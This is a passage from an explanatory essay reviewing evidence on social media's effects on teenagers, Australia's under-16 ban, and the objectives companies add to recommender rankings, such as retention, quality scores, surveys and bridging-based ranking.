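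In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that most of this evidence is correlational, and that young people who already have problems may turn to social media more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents for *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Twenge and Haidt objected that this figure combined social media with television and girls with boys, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

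The two sides also disagree about what the experiments show. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that experiments lasting under a week mostly capture withdrawal, and that longer ones tend to find benefits. If so, longer breaks should help more. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu et al., 2025) pooled ten experiments with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction, and no link between the length of the break and its effect.

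The 2020 election study gives Haidt's side some support. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations, while every other group's improvement was less than half as large. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so another study needs to repeat it. They also report that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. Leaving Instagram improved this age group's mood by about 17% of that amount. But five extra weeks without one app can't show how much of a 14-year trend Instagram caused.

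Haidt's best answer to the small effects is that the harm may be collective. A girl who stays off Instagram still has friends who spend their evenings on it, so comparing her with them, or paying her to leave, misses part of the effect. Bursztyn and colleagues' results make this more believable, since students who didn't use TikTok valued a campus-wide break more than its users did. But a collective effect is hard to distinguish from other changes that affected a whole generation.

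School phone bans come closer to testing what happens when a whole group stops, because they apply to every student at once. Allcott and colleagues' brief cites several recent studies in which such bans improved students' well-being, their grades or both. The bans also stop messaging and games during lessons, so the gains can't be attributed to reduced social media use alone.

The evidence fits a small average effect of social media on teenagers, possibly larger for girls and young women. It doesn't establish that social media caused most of the rise in distress, but the experiments so far couldn't have ruled that out.

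### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia began the largest collective test on 10 December 2025, when it required big platforms to close the accounts of users under 16. The prime minister said the platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first days, according to the Greek newspaper report *Social Media... τέλος* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2026).

Australia's social media ban for under-16s didn't keep most of them off the platforms. A team led by Courtney Barnes surveyed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16 just before the ban and again three months later, and published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in June 2026. The Conversation's *85% of kids evade social media bans in Australia* (2026) reported that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Two-thirds had faced an age check, but the most common kind only asked them to state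 their age.

The team also compared teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it, who are otherwise much alike, and found no meaningful difference in use. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those aged 16 and over, according to The Straits Times' *Australia teen social media ban has little impact*. The government had already blamed the companies in March for failing to obey the law.

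Nobody has yet measured how the ban affected teenagers' mental health. If most of them kept using social media, a finding of no change would be little evidence about its effects. Australia's online safety regulator is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. Headspace, a youth mental health service, says that about one in ten teenagers who visit its centres mention the ban as a reason for seeking help, but it has no comparable figure for how many the ban has helped.

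Another team surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 in the six weeks before the ban and plans to follow them for a year. Those who had started using social media younger reported more anxiety and depression, while having an account was less strongly linked to these problems, according to ETV Bharat's *Delaying Children's First Use Of Social Media May Protect Their Mental Health* (2026). Delay may protect children, or families who allow early use may differ in other ways. Only a quarter of these children intended to stop using social media when the ban began.

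### The product or its tuning

Someone who leaves Facebook loses its ranking formula, their friends' holiday photos, their groups and the chance to compare themselves with other people there. Losing any of these could explain an improvement in mood. Facebook can also do harm without ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that it worsened students' mental health as it spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

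People also want to cut down on products that don't use a recommender. In the 2020 survey, the apps that participants most wanted to use less included messaging apps and web browsers, as well as Facebook and YouTube. The collective trap can also arise without a ranking formula, since Maya would feel left out even if TikTok showed its videos in random order.

The deactivation studies could also miss harm from tuning for engagement. All the time people saved on Instagram, and about three-quarters of the time they saved on Facebook, went to other phone apps, including TikTok and YouTube. If engagement ranking does similar damage on those apps, people who switched to them escaped little of it. The chronological-feed experiments isolated the effect of ranking and detected no change in well-being. People spent less time on the platforms with a chronological feed, but the experiments didn't measure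 whether they had wanted to.

Engagement targets can still make both problems worse. A team can meet a retention target by making the app more rewarding or by making it more unpleasant to stay away, for instance by reminding people what their friends are doing without them. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies can profit from making non-users feel left out.

Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing features that are addictive, in their sense, from those that are merely engaging by whether users would choose in advance to have them. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to its current ranking or a new one and letting both groups set limits on their own use. If the new ranking adds ten minutes to daily use and people set their limits about ten minutes higher, they probably wanted the extra time. If they keep the old limits, or pay more to have them, the ranking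 has added time they would rather not have spent.

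## Which objectives to add, and what happened when they were added

If a target leaves out much of what users value, the obvious remedy is to add it. Companies' main candidates are long-term retention, quality scores, item-level surveys, user controls, bridging-based ranking and direct measures of well-being. Much of the evidence from inside the industry comes from the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up. Companies and academics have since published larger tests.

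### One formula with five added terms

Five of the six candidates can enter a ranking formula directly:

score = engagement + r × return + q × quality + s × survey + c × rejection + b × bridging

Engagement is the usual weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and so on. Return is the predicted chance that the user comes back tomorrow. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 that is the same for every viewer. Survey is the predicted chance that this user would call the post worth their time, and rejection is the predicted chance of a "not interested" tap. Bridging is the approval that the post is likely to get from people who usually disagree with each other. The company chooses the weights r, q, s, c and b, and the weight on rejection, c, is negative. Well-being has no term because nobody can say how much a single post changes it.

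The table adds one term at a time to the scores of the two posts from the first section, the friend's holiday photo and the angry claim about a politician. All the added figures are invented except X's weight of −43.

| Term added | Photo: prediction | Angry claim: prediction | Weight | Photo: score | Angry claim: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Return tomorrow | 61% | 63% | 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
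| Quality | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| "Worth your time" | 70% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | 0.3% | −43 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Approval from both sides | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Four of the five terms rank the photo above the angry claim. The return term doesn't, because in this example the user is slightly more likely to come back to see how the argument went. The weights matter as much as the terms, since at any weight below 0.1 the "worth your time" term would leave the angry claim on top.

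Real formulas often have hundreds of terms, and participants at the workshop had no agreed way to find the weights that keep the most users in the long run. Testing each combination of weights takes a large experiment that runs for months, so companies can test only a few. Looking at past behaviour is quicker but misleading. People who write comments may return more often because they were already keen users, in which case showing everyone more posts that attract comments won't make them return more often.

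### Retention, and whether habit can raise it

According to *Ranking by engagement*, platforms' leaders would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. But nobody can trace a user's return to a single post, so engineers look for earlier signs. Workshop participants found that slow, deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, predicted retention better than quick ones. Pinterest predicts whether people will revisit what they have saved, which raised retention in a test on 24 million users, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a listener will return to a podcast, album or playlist.

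Retention corrects some of the faults of engagement. Clickbait raises clicks at first but later drives people away, which is why the long-run tests at Facebook and YouTube favoured quality scores that a two-week test would have rejected. But habit can also raise retention. The Spotify engineers hypothesise that recommendations satisfy people by fostering "item-level listening habits". A listener may be glad of a weekly history podcast, but the bonus experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that habit also sustains social media use that many people try to restrict.

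In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, users keep returning as long as sessions bring them any benefit. A platform tracking retention would therefore detect a problem only once the benefit had disappeared. It would miss the problem even then if users misjudged the platform's pull on them or returned because all their friends were there.

Rewarding the early signs can also bring back the original problem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports higher retention from a system whose signals include "rabbit hole" browsing from one pin to the next. Such browsing may be harmless, but the European Commission uses the same phrase for what it wants TikTok to prevent.

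### Quality scores

Companies get quality scores from paid raters, from classifiers trained on the raters' labels, or from simple rules. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has scored pages by how much search traffic they receive. Pinterest also ranks by signals other than engagement. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, warned that ranking by engagement alone can surface the "car crash we can't look away from", according to Social Media Today.

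Participants at the workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase long-term retention. They also reported a conflict between quality and predicted engagement, but this is hard to establish from the posts that people see. In a feed that ranks by both, a post with low predicted engagement reaches the top only if its quality score is high, and a post with a low quality score reaches it only if its predicted engagement is high. The two can therefore appear to conflict among the posts people see even if they are unrelated across all posts. The participants knew about this problem and still thought the conflict was often real.

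A quality score is useful only if its classifier measures the intended quality. Researchers on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an experiment described below, planned to promote comments that a classifier rated as nuanced. They dropped the classifier after finding that it mostly detected length, so a platform using its score would have rewarded padding. They also dropped their detectors for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive comments.

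### Asking people about single items

Surveys come closer to what an individual user values, but few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views. If the company trained one model on all its data, clicks and watch time would outweigh these answers. Kuaishou therefore trains a separate part of the network on the answers and uses that part's predictions to adjust the main ranking. In live tests, this improved the company's satisfaction measures.

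Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so it rarely gets answers from those who disliked a video enough to leave at once. Li and colleagues checked the survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also engaged more. That is reassuring, but the answers add less information the more closely they correlate with engagement.

The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2. Suppose users would find half of all posts worth their time, and a model marks half of all posts as likely to qualify. With a correlation of 0.2, users would find 60% of the marked posts worth their time, and 40% of the rest.

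Even so, a weak prediction can improve a feed when it applies to every post. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question isn't about accuracy, so people apparently consider some misinformation a poor use of their time.

At the time of the workshop, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Meta has since reported some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Facebook asks random viewers how well a video matches their interests. When its older rules classed a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. Facebook now ranks videos slightly higher when the model predicts a good match and lower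 when it predicts a poor one. In a test on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved.

However, the question measures interest, which is not the same as value. Someone with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that diet videos match their interests.

Other researchers at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), compared three questions in *Retentive Relevance*. They collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries and tested whether the answers to each question helped predict who would return the next day.

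| Answers added to the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

The team then trained a model to predict p, the chance of a positive answer to the last question, and adjusted each video's score as follows:

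- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p), so that the penalty grows as p falls.
- If p is in between, change nothing, because the prediction is too uncertain.

In a 14-day test, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" taps by 2.6%, so people apparently saw fewer videos they objected to. Retention barely improved, with sessions per user rising by 0.03%.

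Bakhshi and colleagues present the return question as the best of the three because it predicts retention. But a person who can't stop watching would also expect to return. The "worth your time" question comes closest to asking about value, but its answers added nothing to the researchers' predictions of who would come back, so a company that chose its survey questions by how well they predict retention would discard it.

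Survey wording is also a problem. Workshop participants found it hard to get respondents to choose anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

### Buttons and settings

User controls let people correct the feed. According to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023), tapping "Show More" on a video temporarily raises the ranking score of that video and others like it, and tapping "Show Less" temporarily lowers it. These taps add information that likes don't contain, since Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer such posts.

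On most platforms, however, only a few per cent of people use any control other than following accounts. In an internal Meta test, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. This setting changes the display and not the ranking, but defaults matter for ranking controls too. Neither figure measures what people want, since many people in both cases never thought about the setting.

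Controls can still help people who don't use them, because a platform can use the responses of those who do to predict what everyone else would reject. In a 2022 Facebook test, adding predicted dislikes to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

A platform could also ask people once for their general priorities instead of collecting thousands of taps. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested this idea on chatbot replies. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order. The researchers tried four ways of adding people's stated priorities, and none detectably improved on that result. Adding people's feedback on specific replies in their other conversations helped very slightly. If feeds are similar, asking about specific posts will work better than asking about general priorities.

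User satisfaction is a poor test of whether a control works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites research in which fake controls made users more satisfied and real controls had large effects that people failed to notice.

### Approval from people who disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal across a divide. Suppose Democrats would rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 1, while both would rate another post 3. Both posts average 3, but a system that scores each post by the lower of its two ratings gives the first a 1 and the second a 3, so a post can no longer rise by pleasing one side and angering the other.

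The workshop's participants commonly found that content approved by a varied audience tended to be of higher quality. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience contained less bullying and were more helpful and respectful. Twitter used a related method to choose which corrective notes to display under misleading tweets, and its researchers found that the chosen notes were more helpful and accurate.

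A platform that uses this method has to decide which divide matters. It could also bury a justified complaint from a minority because the majority doesn't want to hear it.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest public test of such ideas ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning the American presidential election. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new rankings, had judges select three, and added two of their own. They tested all five on 9,386 American adults who had installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' usual rankings.

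The platforms' own formulas still selected most of the posts that the extension rearranged, so the experiment tested changes made on top of engagement ranking, not a replacement for it.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in hostility, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
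| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

The measure of hostility compares how people feel about their own party and the other one. Across all five rankings, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the narrowing equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

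This result could plausibly be due to chance, because the researchers measured ten main outcomes and it was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and earlier experiments found effects of similar size. The evidence for bridging itself is weaker, because the two rankings that relied on it most directly, Uprank Bridging and Diverse Approval, produced no significant change on their own.

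Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues take the increase on X as a sign that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best even for its own business. But people may also have spent longer on X because they scrolled further to find the posts they came for. Diverse Approval, the only ranking that replaced most political posts with posts meant for both sides, reduced time on X.

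Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Add News reduced hostility more than any other ranking but also worsened the experiences people reported. A platform that wanted both less hostility and better experiences would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

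The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not detectably improve.

The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. They expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because politicians and other creators would then have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate the language a bridging classifier rewards.

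### Ten days with fewer hostile posts

The trial on X mentioned in the Facebook section tested a single, narrower change. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. It flagged posts with at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of the average feed.

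The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. People who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became 2.5 points cooler. While scrolling, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and the second group reported increases of about the same size. The effects on mood were no longer detectable after the experiment.

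Demoting the flagged posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Piccardi and colleagues also found that these posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, which may explain the result.

The week-long trial changed feelings about as much as the six-month one. The effect may appear quickly and then stay level. But in the shorter trial, Piccardi and colleagues selected people who had political posts in their feeds and told them to use X daily through the browser, so their participants had more exposure to the intervention. Both trials found small effects, whereas Meta's 2020 election experiments found none. Meta's experiments changed which sources people saw or the order of posts, without singling out hostile posts.

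### Measuring well-being directly

Since well-being can't be a term in the ranking formula, a company can only use it to judge whole versions of a feed, by surveying people who have the new version and people who don't. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effects on well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations, so the surveys have to be very large. By a standard calculation, a product team needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01.

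Questions about specific experiences work better than questions about general well-being. Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week, and ranking changes often affect the answers. When Instagram hid like counts in a test, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being didn't change. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly raise teenagers' general well-being.

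An average can also obscure large changes among the users who matter most. A 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a method developed at YouTube that aims to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users who do the most of it, instead of lowering the average.

Lerman argues that platforms should combine behavioural data with direct measures of well-being and with surveys that prompt people to reflect. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, 2023) describes an experiment with Meta that takes a similar approach, in which volunteers' feeds respond to their feedback over several months.

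### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

A term added for users' benefit can have the opposite effect, because the recommender learns from whatever it causes people to watch. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds that urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, the platform added a bonus b to the clips' scores for a random group of users:

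score = usual score + b

The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in an average user's daily feed.

During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in this group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender learned that some users liked celebrity videos, which their feeds had rarely included. It then showed them more entertainment, including 4% more videos about games, long after the bonus had ended.

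Two findings support this explanation. The effects lasted after the campaign, and viewing of live streams, which the bonus didn't apply to, stayed the same. But only about 18% of the group saw a reminder, so the estimate implies that one short clip raised late-night use by 93% among people who saw it because of the bonus. An effect that large needs a second study to confirm it.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between videos and users' preferences. Nobody asked the users whether they agreed, or measured how they slept. The campaign failed at its aim of getting people to put their phones down.

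### Added terms or different incentives

Nearly all the added objectives that companies have published also raised engagement or retention. This could mean that users' interests and the company's mostly coincide, or that companies launch and publicise only the changes that help them. Cases where an addition helps users but permanently hurts the company are more informative, and there the record is discouraging. Facebook's leadership wouldn't extend a fix for harmful reshares if it noticeably lowered the company's main metric.

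Critics conclude that the incentives have to change first. Lerman also argues that tackling polarisation, misinformation and poor mental health separately does not remove what she sees as their common source.

But different incentives wouldn't be enough either, since even the well-meaning company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't tell whether users are interested or just tempted. A platform needs a measure to put in the formula, and its incentives determine how much weight that measure gets.

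Outside pressure can change that weight without changing the business model. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms also use quality scores to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. A law requiring long holdout tests and publication of the results would add to that pressure.

### Who chooses, and for whom

At present the companies choose both the objectives and the weights. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* shows how hard it is to do this more openly. It combines earlier lists of values with the results of a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and civil society, almost all of whom lived in the United States. The resulting list has more than 30 values, including privacy, entertainment and environmental sustainability, but no weights. Many of the values conflict, as free expression does with safety, and the paper describes fair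 procedures for settling such conflicts as an open problem.

A company that surveys users to decide what to promote still influences the result, because it writes the questions. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that it can use to justify a controversial demotion.

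Adding any objective other than the user's own choices can also be criticised as paternalistic. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes a hard case. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research shows that diet videos harm such people. Should it refuse to show them the diet videos they ask for? Showing the videos could harm the person, but refusing means acting on a medical guess that the person never agreed to.

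The objection is weaker against item-level surveys and self-set limits, which rely on users' own judgement, than against quality scores and bridging, which can demote a post that a user would say they want. Ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, since it favours users' impulses over their considered preferences.

People will try to exploit any new measure. Researchers found in 2019 that some Twitter users reported posts to benefit their own accounts or causes. Platforms respond by limiting how much reports count, or by giving more weight to reports from users whose earlier reports proved reliable. Surveys are harder to manipulate because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. But the platform ranks content by predicted survey answers, and creators can learn which features raise the prediction.

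### What would count as success

In an online discussion of the alignment argument, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure whether such a system is aligned with its users. The engineer wrote that people surely prefer its suggestions to random ones, so by that standard it is already aligned. Another commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations to spend less time there, proposed the higher standard that users should be better off because the system exists.

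The engineer also raised the harder problem of how to interpret cancellations. If Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries that people say they want and more subscribers cancelled, it would be unclear whether they hadn't really wanted the documentaries or had been paying for a service they would rather do without.

A later survey might settle this where a cancellation can't. Netflix could give a random group the documentaries for six months, then ask everyone, including those who had cancelled, whether they were happy with how they had spent their evenings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest to such a test by tracking use, experiences and well-being together. In the results for X, use rose, reported experiences across the platforms got worse and well-being stayed the same.

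### Limits instead of objectives

Time caps, compulsory breaks and bans on autoplay limit what the ranking formula can achieve but don't change the formula itself. They don't require anyone to estimate what a post is worth, and the recommender can't learn to get around a hard cap as it did with the sleep reminder.

But a cap treats wanted and unwanted minutes alike. Suppose Ana wants to spend 30 minutes a day on an app and usually spends 60, while Ben wants to watch 90 minutes of lectures and does. A 45-minute cap would cut 15 minutes that Ana didn't want, but also 45 that Ben did. Better ranking could in principle help Ana without affecting Ben, but only if the platform could tell which minutes each of them wanted.

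Limits that people set for themselves avoid this problem, and they cut use by 16% in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues. These limits help only people who know they overuse an app and are willing to act on it, so they are less suitable for children. The states that sued Meta chose a hard cap for teenagers.

A cap also does nothing about what people see before they reach it. Ana's 45 minutes could still consist mostly of angry posts.
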